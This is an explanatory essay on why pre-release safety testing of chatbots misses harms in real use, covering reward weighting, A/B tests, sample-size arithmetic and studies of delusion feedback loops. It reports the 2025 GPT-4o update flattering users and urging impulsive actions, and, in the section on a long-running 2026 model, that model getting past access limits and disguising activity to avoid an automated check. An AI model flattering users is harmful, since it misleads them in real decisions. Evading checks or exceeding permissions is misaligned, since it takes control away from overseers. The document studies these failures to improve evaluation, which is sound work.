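# Why safety work before release can miss what happens when people use language models

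## How a chatbot is made safe and checked before release

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude consists of a large language model and the product that a company builds around it. The model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The companies that make these models train them to refuse dangerous requests and to treat users well, and they test each new model before the public can use it. These tests, called pre-release evaluations, catch many faults, but some harms have come to light only once people were using the product in their own lives. A fault that the tests miss can affect a great many people. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) reports that more than one billion people use ChatGPT each week.

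The problems a test can catch depend on what the tester includes in it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in detail how one large developer makes and checks a chatbot before release. The company published it in May, after withdrawing an update to its model GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT too eager to please.

### From base model to product

Training on raw text produces a base model, which can continue a recipe or a court judgment but has not yet learned to answer questions consistently. At OpenAI, the next step is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the developer rates the model's responses to a prompt and adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

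The ratings combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its Model Spec (the company's public description of how its models should behave) and whether users like the reply. The model's behaviour depends on how the developer weights these signals. In an invented example, a user proposes a poor business plan. A frank reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.5 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank reply scores higher, by 0.80 to 0.58. If the two signals count equally, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65, and training pushes the model towards flattery even though each reply's accuracy and approval scores have not changed.

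OpenAI also tries out many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. The combined model needs its own checks because the changes can interact. GPT-4o kept the same name through five major updates in about a year, so a test result for one version may not hold for the next.

People use a language model as part of a larger product, which also includes a system prompt, memory, classifiers, age checks and an interface. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation and can rewrite without retraining the model. Memory carries details from a user's earlier chats into later ones. Classifiers, separate programs that look for forbidden content, can block a request or a reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's tests at launch, lists further layers. ChatGPT applies stricter rules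 to users whom OpenAI knows or predicts to be under 18, and a safeguard called "safety context" combines warning signs from across conversations.

A chatbot product can be safer or less safe than its model's test scores indicate. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an August update to ChatGPT's everyday models, the score for avoiding disallowed sexual content fell from 0.970 for the previous model to 0.914 for the new one, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test with the outer safeguards off. The live product has an additional safeguard to keep graphic material from users, so it is probably safer than the score indicates. Memory can make a product less safe. In May 2025 OpenAI reported cases in which memory had worsened the effects of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests, though it had no evidence that memory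 does so broadly.

### The checks before launch

Most of the checks that OpenAI described in May 2025 are offline evaluations, which involve no live users. The developer runs the model on a fixed set of prompts, and a person or another model grades the answers. The prompts cover mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and OpenAI treats the scores as a proxy for how useful the model will be. The scores show whether a new version does better than the old one on questions that someone has already thought of.

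Safety evaluations often use the same format to test for disallowed content, and a model that falls below the required standard does not launch. In May 2025, the tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, along with high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI was extending its tests to hallucination (invented facts) and deception, but used those more to track progress than to stop a release. So anyone who learns that a test existed also needs to know whether a bad result would have changed anything.

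For its most capable models, OpenAI adds tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and it brings in red teams, people inside and outside the company who attack the model to find out what they can make it do. Playing an adversary is a good way to learn whether a determined person can extract a recipe for a weapon, but it is poorly suited to learning what happens to a lonely user. In *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2025) observed that safety tests with human subjects or several turns of dialogue often assume malicious intent in this way. They described two other routes to harm besides misuse. The user may be harmed in the process, for example by leaning on a sympathetic chatbot and putting off professional help, or may unintentionally harm someone else, for example by trusting a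 biased judgment about a job applicant.

Staff also test the new model by hand, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers spend a good deal of time talking to the model and judge whether it feels right in use. They try to notice things the automated tests don't cover, but their result is an impression, which is hard to compare with a table of scores.

The last step is a small A/B test. Some users get the new model while others keep the old one, and the company compares their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between side-by-side replies, and their patterns of use. This is already a limited release, since members of the public are using the model. The test shows whether people like the new version, but it can easily miss rare problems. If a harmful pattern occurs independently in one conversation in 10,000, a trial of 10,000 conversations has a 37 per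 cent chance of containing no cases. A product with a billion weekly users, each holding one conversation, would produce about 100,000 cases a week.

System cards from 2026 report a wider range of checks. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI took its main safety prompts from difficult examples in production data, the record of real use, because models had come to score near the ceiling on its older test sets. It picked cases in which earlier models had answered badly. That makes the sets good at telling two models apart and useless for estimating how often users meet a bad reply, and the company warns repeatedly that the error rates do not represent average traffic. The card also covers:

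- conversations about self-harm or violence in which typically no single message gives the user's intention away, with and without safety context;
- six categories of test for users under 18, emotional reliance and eating disorders among them;
- long conversations with a simulated user, in which graders mark every reply instead of the last one only;
- conversations in which real users had flagged a factual error;
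- a deployment simulation, which replays past tasks with the new model in place of the old.

The simulation in that card used more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside OpenAI to look for overreach by a coding agent, so it provides little evidence about people who come for advice. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) is limited in much the same way. The company requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches the public, but these reviews concern what a very capable model might do if its containment failed.

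OpenAI developed MentalHealthBench, a newer test set focused on ordinary users, with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI acknowledged that most earlier tests in this field had concentrated on emergencies and neglected everyday troubles. Its October 2026 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*, includes a section on the test set. Adding tests also reveals trade-offs. According to Clubic's *ChatGPT passe à GPT-6.2*, a French press report on the November 2026 release, compliance with the under-18 rules in hard conversations about emotional dependence rose from 77.1 to 94.3 per cent. The success rate fell from 60.6 to 48.6 per cent on a different test, which measured whether the model departs from its default behaviour when a user legitimately asks it to.

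### Four things one can measure

Martin, an invented user, has quarrelled with his sister over the sale of their late mother's flat. He asks a chatbot for advice two or three evenings a week for six weeks. At first he wants help wording an email. By the fourth week he is asking whether his sister has always used him. In the sixth week he stops answering her calls and cancels a meeting with a mediator.

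Most safety evaluations assess single replies, as Ibrahim and colleagues noted from reviews of the field. For example, a tester gives the model a message from the fourth week and marks the answer against a written rubric. The answer is courteous, contains nothing the policy forbids, and passes.

She can instead measure *the whole product* by sending the same message through the chatbot as it is set up on Martin's phone. Its memory holds four weeks of his side of the story and nothing of his sister's. The answer may favour him more than the bare model's did. It may also be more careful, if a safeguard has detected signs of distress.

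To measure *a conversation or a series of conversations*, she would read the six weeks in order. Perhaps the chatbot questioned Martin's account in half of its replies at first and in none by the end. No single reply would fail the rubric, but the change across the replies is a problem. Harm that builds up through repeated exchanges is called interaction harm. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a student who talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each response passes the standard tests, while the student's decisions and attachments slowly shift.

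Even for plain misuse, tests of single replies and tests of longer exchanges can reveal different weaknesses in the same model, so someone who saw only one set of results could worry about the wrong topics. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor on single harmful requests, mainly those about illegal substances. In tests with several turns, it did better than its predecessor on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations.

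The last thing to measure is the *user outcome*, which includes what Martin now believes about his sister, how he sleeps, and what happened because he missed the meeting. The transcript doesn't reliably show any of this. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest validated questionnaires, such as a scale for regret over a decision, and records of what people do afterwards, such as whether they follow the system's suggestion. Even these measures would not show whether the chatbot left Martin worse off, because he might have broken with his sister without it, and if she really did cheat him, the distance may have done him good. Showing that would require a comparison with people like him who did not use the chatbot or who used a different version. Whether a person is worse off is also a separate question from how often the model misbehaves, since a user may ignore a reply that breaks the model's policy,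 or become isolated even though the model followed its policy throughout.

### Three senses in which a check can miss something

When a harm surfaces after release, "the tests missed it" can mean different things, and the remedy depends on which.

The plainest kind of failure is an *untested failure*, in which nobody tested for the behaviour before launch. When OpenAI released the GPT-4o update, it had researchers working on emotional reliance, but its launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI's later *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced test sets for emotional reliance and for conversations with signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, and reported results from running them retrospectively on that August's version of ChatGPT's default model. The share of acceptable replies was 0.507 on the first set and 0.273 on the second. The same version scored 0.874 on prompts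 about the intent to self-harm, for which a test already existed. After an update in October, the scores on the two new sets rose to 0.976 and 0.926.

Some of this contrast comes from how the tests were built. OpenAI built the new test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score poorly on them. The scores still show that the model had a serious weakness that earlier testing could have found. Developers can address this kind of gap by writing the missing test and using its results when they decide whether to launch. By the time of GPT-5.1, OpenAI had made both sets part of its standard safety review.

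A *misjudged frequency* is harder to fix. In this case the developer tested for the behaviour but overestimated or underestimated how often it would occur in use. For the August 2026 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI tested the model in long conversations about self-harm with simulated users. The share of unacceptable messages rose from 3.3 per cent for the previous model to 9.9 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Yet when the company tried the model on live users, it saw no increase in undesirable responses on self-harm. The simulated users may have behaved differently from real ones, or the live trial may have been too coarse to detect a change in something so uncommon. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy.

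Writing more prompts of the same kind would not resolve this doubt, which is about how the prompts relate to what people type. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of mental health testing in general: the test sets are mostly small and simulated, and nobody knows how closely their language matches real usage. Four of the six authors work at Slingshot AI, a vendor in this field, so they have an interest in the matter. But OpenAI's own system cards support the criticism. They warn that the error rates they report don't represent real traffic, so OpenAI has to find out how often errors occur in use some other way.

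Finally, there is the *unknown effect*. The developer knows what the model writes, and may even know how often, but does not know how it affects people. In OpenAI's emotional reliance test, a grading model compares each reply with a policy on unhealthy attachment, and the score of 0.976 is the share of replies that comply. The score is easy to misread because it does not measure whether any user became attached. The A/B test does involve people, but a thumbs-up from Martin shows only that he liked a reply when he read it, and he would very likely have enjoyed hearing that he was right about his sister. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a grader can identify manipulative language in a reply without establishing whether it swayed anyone's decision. Finding that out requires observing the people who read the reply.

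## Two cases in which the checks passed and the problem appeared in use

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had done well on the company's tests and in its trial with users. OpenAI's post-mortem and later reporting from inside the company make this one of the best-documented cases of a chatbot fault that testing missed. The second case, which OpenAI described in July 2026, involves a model that only OpenAI staff could use.

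### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The first signs came in March, a month before the launch. In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) reported that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and other leaders received a series of puzzling emails that month from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. Altman asked some of his staff to look into the emails.

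Meanwhile, engineers were preparing the next version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. They built many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. The candidate OpenAI released combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added a reward signal to the training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies.

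The offline tests generally looked good. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in the A/B test, users preferred the replies of this candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

The staff who tried the model by hand were less happy, and accounts differ on how clearly they objected. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers found the model's behaviour slightly off but did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became a formal finding. How clearly the testers objected matters because a vague unease is much easier to overrule than a specific fault.

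OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good test results because a few people disliked how it felt. It released the update on 24 and 25 April, and later called this the wrong decision. Users quickly complained about absurd praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. More seriously, OpenAI found that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

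On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, which was quick but could only reduce the problem. On Monday 28 April it began returning everyone to an earlier version, which took about a day.

The earlier version had the same fault in a milder form. Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025) quotes Altman's complaint that "the last couple of" updates had made the personality too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the late March version that OpenAI restored was one of those updates. The company kept it because it did not want to lose gains in mathematics, science and coding. The public release exposed a sudden jump in flattery within three days, but a smaller increase had already been in use for a month and stayed in use after the rollback. An A/B test can also miss such an increase, because it compares a candidate with the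 version already in use and cannot show that both are too flattering.

### Why user approval hid the fault

OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened the influence of a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. Thumbs ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed the error on too much focus on short-term feedback.

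OpenAI called its fuller explanation an early assessment and wrote only that each change "may have played a part". Employees gave Hill and Valentino-DeVries a simpler account, that OpenAI had given too much weight to the exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could test how much the thumbs signal contributed by retraining the model without it, keeping the other changes, and comparing the two versions. The post-mortem contains no such comparison. The mechanism is plausible and comes from people who could see the training process, but nobody outside OpenAI can check it.

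The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this fault because it relied partly on the same kind of rating used in training. If training favours replies that earn a thumbs-up, a test that counts thumbs-ups will mostly confirm that the training worked.

A larger trial would not have helped. Suppose users give a thumbs-up to 70 per cent of rated replies from the old version and 73 per cent from the new one, and flattery accounts for the whole difference. With 10,000 independent ratings for each version, the gap is nearly five times its standard error, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. With 100,000 each, it is nearly fifteen times. A larger trial makes a rare fault easier to find, but if users approve of the fault, it only makes the company more confident that it should launch. Counting how many users return the next day wouldn't help either if flattered users return more often. The trial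 has to include a measure other than approval, such as a grader's reading of a sample of replies, or a question to users some weeks later about how a decision turned out.

Users complained loudly as soon as the update was public, but a trial could have missed their objections. Trial results are averages, and an average can rise even when a minority detests the change. A thumbs rating also applies to only one reply, while the complaints were about a pattern across several. Users noticed that pattern over time and compared their experiences in public, which people in a small trial probably had little chance to do.

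Not everyone disliked the model's manner. Fortune (2026) reported that some users protested when OpenAI announced it would retire GPT-4o that February, partly because they found its successor cold. About 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's users, perhaps 100,000 people, still chose the old model every day. The protesters were defending GPT-4o in general, which is weaker evidence than if they had defended its flattery in particular. Still, a company that relied on their approval would have kept the model. Anthropic has since found that users of its chatbot also tend to rate risky conversations favourably.

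### What OpenAI promised, and what it did

In its first statement, OpenAI promised to steer its training away from sycophancy, let more users test models before launch, and offer a choice of personalities. In its post-mortem of 2 May, it said it would also test for sycophancy before each release, improve its offline and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing. Problems with behaviour or personality could block a launch even when the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also planned an optional "alpha" phase, in which volunteers would try some models early, and said it would announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

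The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the clearest evidence that OpenAI kept its promise. OpenAI had scored the model's replies for sycophancy in conversations representative of real use, and had used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the sycophancy score (lower is better) fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model, a drop of 64 per cent. In a random sample of replies from early A/B tests with real users, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

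The April trial lacked a check like this second measurement, in which a grader judged each reply whether or not the user had liked it. The two results agree fairly well, which is a good sign for the offline test. However, the company had trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score. If it used the same or a similar grader to check the result, both figures may overstate the improvement. Some outside evidence agrees with OpenAI's. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026, says that researchers from the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. It also says that the non-profit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce delusional beliefs or encourage unhealthy dependence.

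Sycophancy itself is harder to track after GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) covers the model that became ChatGPT's default in May 2026. Its safety results include long simulated conversations about mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI also reviewed replies on these subjects during its live trials. The results do not include a separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may well have measured sycophancy, but readers cannot tell from those results whether ordinary flattery has returned.

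OpenAI has also improved its other tests. Before releasing GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it used past traffic to forecast how often the model would produce disallowed content in conversations like those of ordinary users. This was an early use of such forecasts.

OpenAI seems to have kept its promise to announce small changes well. The Indian Express' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT to cut ‘cringe’ replies and improve answer quality* describes a public announcement of a change for GPT-5.3 Instant that was largely in tone. OpenAI published a separate card, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), for the change of default models in August 2026, and its index of such documents, *Deployment safety*, lists more for updates that October. These documents include bad results. In the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, for example, the score for handling requests for gore fell from 0.867 to 0.703, which OpenAI marked as a statistically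 significant change. It released the model anyway, with extra protection for users it believed to be under 18.

OpenAI also let users choose among personalities in 2025. Public information doesn't clearly show, though, whether the alpha phase ever took place or whether OpenAI now formally approves a model's behaviour at each launch. OpenAI introduced alignment tests that can block GPT-6 Astra from internal use, but these check whether a model oversteps its permissions and reveal little about whether it flatters users. The most convincing evidence would be a launch that OpenAI stopped because of the model's personality, despite good A/B results.

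The commercial pressure that favoured HH continued into the autumn of 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI says that people return because the product is useful. That is surely true of many of them, but people had also returned more often to HH.

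### The long-running model of 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes unwanted behaviour in a model the company had built to work alone on difficult problems for very long periods. The model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Pre-release evaluations had not captured the behaviour when OpenAI gave some employees monitored access to the model.

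Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction. This one often kept trying, and sometimes found a way around it. In one case, OpenAI had told it to share its results only inside the company, but the public contest it was working on asked entrants to post theirs openly. The model followed the contest's instructions and got past the limits on outside access to do so. In another case, it disguised part of its activity so that an automated check would not block it. It disclosed this in both its comments to the user and its written reasoning.

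OpenAI gives two reasons why its tests and controls could miss such behaviour. It had designed its evaluations for shorter tasks, and the model turned out to be worse at remembering its instructions during long ones. Many safety controls also checked one action at a time, so they could allow every step of a sequence that led to something nobody would have approved. Martin's six weeks of advice presented a similar difficulty.

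Limited use exposed the behaviour because real tasks ran long enough for it to appear and because OpenAI was watching. OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the incidents. It then trained the model to keep track of its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole course of a task and can interrupt it. To check the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. However, OpenAI gives no counts, and a replayed task does not always go wrong in the same way.

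OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. It also found that improving the model on the new tests led to safer behaviour in use. If that result holds up, it is a good argument for building tests from incidents. OpenAI later tightened its procedure further, after its earlier models attacked the AI company Hugging Face, by requiring a period of restricted use before staff could use GPT-6 Astra more widely as a coding agent.

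A limited release of this kind works better for an internal agent than it would for a public chatbot. An agent that breaks a restriction leaves a record of its actions, which a reviewer can compare with what the user allowed. The employee who set the task will usually object once they learn of the breach. When a chatbot flatters someone into a bad decision, it may break no rule and draw no complaint. Employees are also a poor stand-in for the public. They know the system is experimental, and few are likely to rely on it during a mental breakdown, so a staff trial could run for months without including the kind of users who were most at risk from GPT-4o.

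Monitoring also finds only what someone has decided to look for. In spring 2025, OpenAI had a team that investigated misuse of ChatGPT. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but did not yet search conversations for signs of psychological distress.

### What a post-mortem can and cannot establish

Both accounts contain details that no outsider could have discovered, such as the new reward signal and the decision to overrule the testers. An insider can connect a change in training to a change in behaviour and explain why each check failed to stop it. But the company chooses what to include, and the public learned only from journalists who had talked to employees that there was a disagreement over whether staff had named sycophancy before the launch.

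Post-mortems are also a poor guide to how much weight a warning deserves, because nobody writes them for harmless updates. To judge fairly whether OpenAI should have heeded the testers' unease, one would need to know not only that it rolled back the update but also how often testers feel uneasy about models that then cause no trouble. If they express unease before every launch, blocking releases on their word would stop many harmless updates.

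For the same reason, we cannot tell from these two cases how common such misses are. They might be two failures among a handful of releases or among hundreds, and some faults will never have drawn enough attention for anyone to write them up. Counting post-mortems would give too low a number even for GPT-4o, because only one of its updates got one, although by Altman's description at least two were too sycophantic.

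## Why testing the model alone cannot settle whether users are harmed

Post-mortems explain how particular faults got past particular tests. Some researchers argue more generally that testing a model on its own, however well, cannot show whether it harms people, because the harm also depends on who the user is and what they and the chatbot have already said to each other.

### The argument and its roots in safety engineering

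Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to check a plant by working out how each component or step could fail, and treated the sum of these checks as a check of the whole. This approach works poorly when software and people interact freely, because the danger can come from how the parts combine. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) applied this lesson to AI in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. They called their approach sociotechnical because it requires evaluators to examine the people who use a system and the society around them, as well as the system itself.

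Weidinger and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed evaluating AI systems at three layers. For misinformation, a capability test measures how often the model gets facts wrong. At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether people believe the false statements, which may depend on who they are and whether the product labels its output clearly. At the systemic impact layer, they look for wider effects, such as a loss of trust in the news. The team considered capability tests essential but insufficient.

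They also collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they knew of up to October 2023. Most belonged to the capability layer. Developers have since added many tests, including the long simulated conversations in OpenAI's recent system cards. The survey is therefore out of date, but the argument doesn't depend on how many tests exist.

Ibrahim and colleagues applied it to conversations with chatbots. One of the five is employed by OpenAI, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. They first object that most tests are static. These tests judge single replies, so they can miss behaviour that is compositional (harmful only through repetition) or emergent (appearing only after several turns). Hiring human testers does not solve this if each judges a single reply. An automated test can be interactive if its simulated user adapts to what the model writes.

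*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a case in which a model helped a user think through a decision, argued for a particular choice at one point, and then went back to helping the user deliberate. A tester who sampled only a reply from before or after that point would have found nothing wrong.

Ibrahim and colleagues also object that tests assume a universal user. Researchers or paid online workers write most of the prompts, and the results are taken to apply to everyone, but models respond differently to different people. Ibrahim and colleagues cite findings that models responded more toxically to African American English than to Standard American English, and that their refusals of dangerous requests varied with who the user appeared to be. A user's emotional state, or whether they treat the chatbot as a friend or a tool, may matter too.

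Weidinger and colleagues' last objection concerns construct validity, which is whether a test measures what its makers claim it measures. They cite a test of harmful stereotypes that used pairs of associated words but included innocuous ones, such as "Norwegian" and "salmon". Better word pairs would fix that test, but a test of a model's replies cannot measure their effect on the user, however it is worded.

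Personalisation makes it harder to judge harm to users by testing the model alone. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that a chatbot with memory behaves differently as it adapts to each user, so auditors who test it without memory may examine behaviour that few users encounter. Two people from the same demographic group can also react differently to the same reply, and one person's view can change over time. Someone who at first enjoys food recommendations based on their culture may later find them reductive.

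Cha's position paper reports no new experiment and covers only harms that users can recognise and report themselves. That leaves out people like Martin, the invented user who fell out with his sister and may be quite happy with the advice that is isolating him. Cha also warns that the obvious remedy, letting the system learn what each user considers harmful, would require users to teach it and give up private information. She expects this burden to fall most heavily on minorities.

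### Harm as a sum over situations

A simple formula shows what a test of the model leaves out. Let *s* be a situation, which includes who the user is, what they have just typed, everything that came before, and the product they are using. Let *r* be a reply the chatbot might give. The expected harm per reply is then

H = Σ P(s) × P(r | s) × P(harm | r, s)

where Σ means adding up over every situation and every possible reply. P(s) is the share of use that takes place in that situation. P(r | s) is the chance that the chatbot gives that reply there. P(harm | r, s) is the chance that the reply leaves this user worse off, given their history, than a better reply would have done. To account for severity, one can multiply each term by how bad the harm would be.

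A test of the model estimates only the middle factor, and only for situations the tester chose. Even this estimate is usually incomplete, since the test may leave out the user's history and the rest of the product. Estimating the share of use requires records of real conversations, and estimating the chance of harm requires studying people.

The last factor can make a large difference. Suppose that a model sometimes encourages users to cut off a relative, and that this advice harms 1 in 1,000 users who are only venting but 1 in 10 who are already isolated. A company puts the model into a general assistant, where 1 per cent of the users who get this advice are isolated, and into a companion app, where half of them are. Each time the model gives the advice, the chance of harm is about 0.2 per cent in the assistant and 5 per cent in the app. The advice is about 25 times as likely to cause harm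 in the app, although the model and its test score are the same. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) likewise argues that safety depends on who is using a system and for what purpose.

One weakness of the formula is that it assigns each harm to a single reply. If harm builds up over six weeks, the last reply may have added only the final small part. Letting *r* stand for a whole series of replies would address this, but there are far too many possible series for anyone to test.

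### Three calculations

The next three examples use invented numbers. In each, "failure" means a reply or conversation that breaks the developer's policy, whether or not it harms anyone.

In the first, hard prompts make up 0.1 per cent of use. A developer's new model fails on 10 per cent of them, down from 20 per cent for the old model, but it is slightly worse on everything else. With 100 million single-prompt conversations a day, the failures add up as follows.

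| Kind of prompt | Share of use | Old failure rate | New failure rate | Old failures a day | New failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.1% | 20% | 10% | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.05% | 9,990 | 49,950 |
| All | 100% | 0.03% | 0.06% | 29,990 | 59,950 |

A developer who tests only hard prompts will report that failures have halved, even though the number that users encounter has doubled. Adding 1,000 ordinary prompts to the test would probably not reveal the problem, because there is a 55 per cent chance that both models would answer all of them correctly.

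The new model may still do less harm in total. It does if a failure on a hard prompt is more than about four times as harmful as a failure on an ordinary one, which could easily be true when the hard prompts concern suicide and the ordinary failures are mild flattery. To find out, the developer would need to know what share of use each kind of prompt makes up and how much harm each kind of failure does, and a test of the model provides neither.

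In the second example, a developer runs 100,000 trials, drawn at random from real use, and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.003 per cent, the chance of finding none would be 0.99997 to the power of 100,000, or about 5 per cent. So with 95 per cent confidence, the developer can rule out only rates above 0.003 per cent. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate just below that would mean nearly 3,000 failures a day. The true number might also be zero, and the developer can't tell which from this test.

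Most test sets are much smaller than this. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, observed in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. In the example, a model that passed 1,000 trials without a failure could still fail about 300,000 times a day.

Jones and colleagues point out that a developer can miss a failure before release even when the test prompts come from the same mix as real ones, because there are too few of them. They suggest sampling many replies to each prompt, since a prompt that produces a safe answer once may produce a dangerous one on the thousandth attempt. If pᵢ is the chance of a bad reply to prompt *i*, the chance of at least one bad reply across *n* prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With enough prompts, at least one bad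 reply becomes nearly certain, even if the chance for each prompt is tiny.

The same formula applies to one person who uses a chatbot a lot. If Martin talks to his chatbot on 15 evenings and gets 20 replies each time, he receives 300 replies. If each reply independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of being seriously bad, his chance of getting at least one such reply is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 26 per cent.

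However, the replies are not independent, because a language model generates each one from the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If those replies took Martin's side against his sister, later ones are more likely to do the same. Users also differ in what they bring up. Suppose 1 per cent of users are in a situation where a tenth of the replies are bad, and no one else gets any bad replies. On average, 0.1 per cent of replies are still bad, but only about 1 per cent of users ever get a bad reply, instead of 26 per cent, and those users get about 30 each.

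A developer who measures only the average rate of bad replies cannot tell whether a quarter of users receive one or two bad replies among 300, or a small group receives them regularly. Most users in the first case probably shrug them off. I expect the second case to do more damage, but someone would have to study the users to be sure.

The chance of a bad reply may also change as a conversation gets longer, as some multi-turn tests have found. If it were 0.1 per cent for each of the first 200 replies and 1 per cent for each of the last 100, Martin's chance of getting at least one bad reply would be about 70 per cent, again assuming that replies are independent. A tester who measured only opening replies would have predicted 26 per cent.

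### How users and models change each other

So far, the examples have treated users' messages as fixed. In practice, users respond to what the chatbot writes, and the chatbot's next reply depends on their response.

*Technological folie à deux* (2025) sets out a theory of how chatbots could reinforce delusions in people with mental illness. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. In the theory, a user mentions a suspicion and the chatbot treats it as plausible. The user becomes more certain and states it more strongly, and the chatbot adapts to the stronger statement. In 300 simulated conversations, paranoia in the simulated user's messages increased paranoia in the replies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and vice versa. No real users took part, so the simulation is evidence about the model's tendency to adapt,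 not about how people respond.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same loop in real conversations. Nineteen people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots donated their chat logs, which contained 390,447 messages. Another language model labelled about 15 per cent of the users' messages and 29 per cent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion.

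The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each delusional message makes later ones more likely, with an effect that fades over time. They separately estimated the user's influence on the chatbot, the chatbot's influence on the user, and the influence of each on their own later messages. They compared this model with one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user, as one would expect if chatbots only echo delusions that people would have developed anyway. The model with influence in both directions fitted far better, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant.

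Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on its own later replies had a half-life of about two and a half replies, and it accumulated because each new delusional reply arrived before the effect of the last had faded. On average, this accumulated influence roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would endorse a delusion, which is direct evidence against the independence assumed in the 26 per cent calculation.

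The study is weaker evidence that chatbots cause delusions. It shows that the chatbot's messages help to predict the user's later ones, but something else could explain both. For example, a man who sleeps less every night may write increasingly delusional messages and draw delusional replies. Those replies would then predict his next messages without having caused them. Only an experiment could rule this out, and the researchers considered one unethical. Most human raters also disagreed with the labelling model on about a third of the user messages it marked as delusional. Many of the participants came from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so the study cannot show how common such loops are.

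Even a milder form of mutual influence is a problem for testers, because the messages people send depend on the model they use. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) measured this in an experiment with 1,893 people. Each participant had at least ten attempts to recreate a picture by describing it to an image generator. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to DALL-E 2, an OpenAI model, and others to its more capable successor, DALL-E 3.

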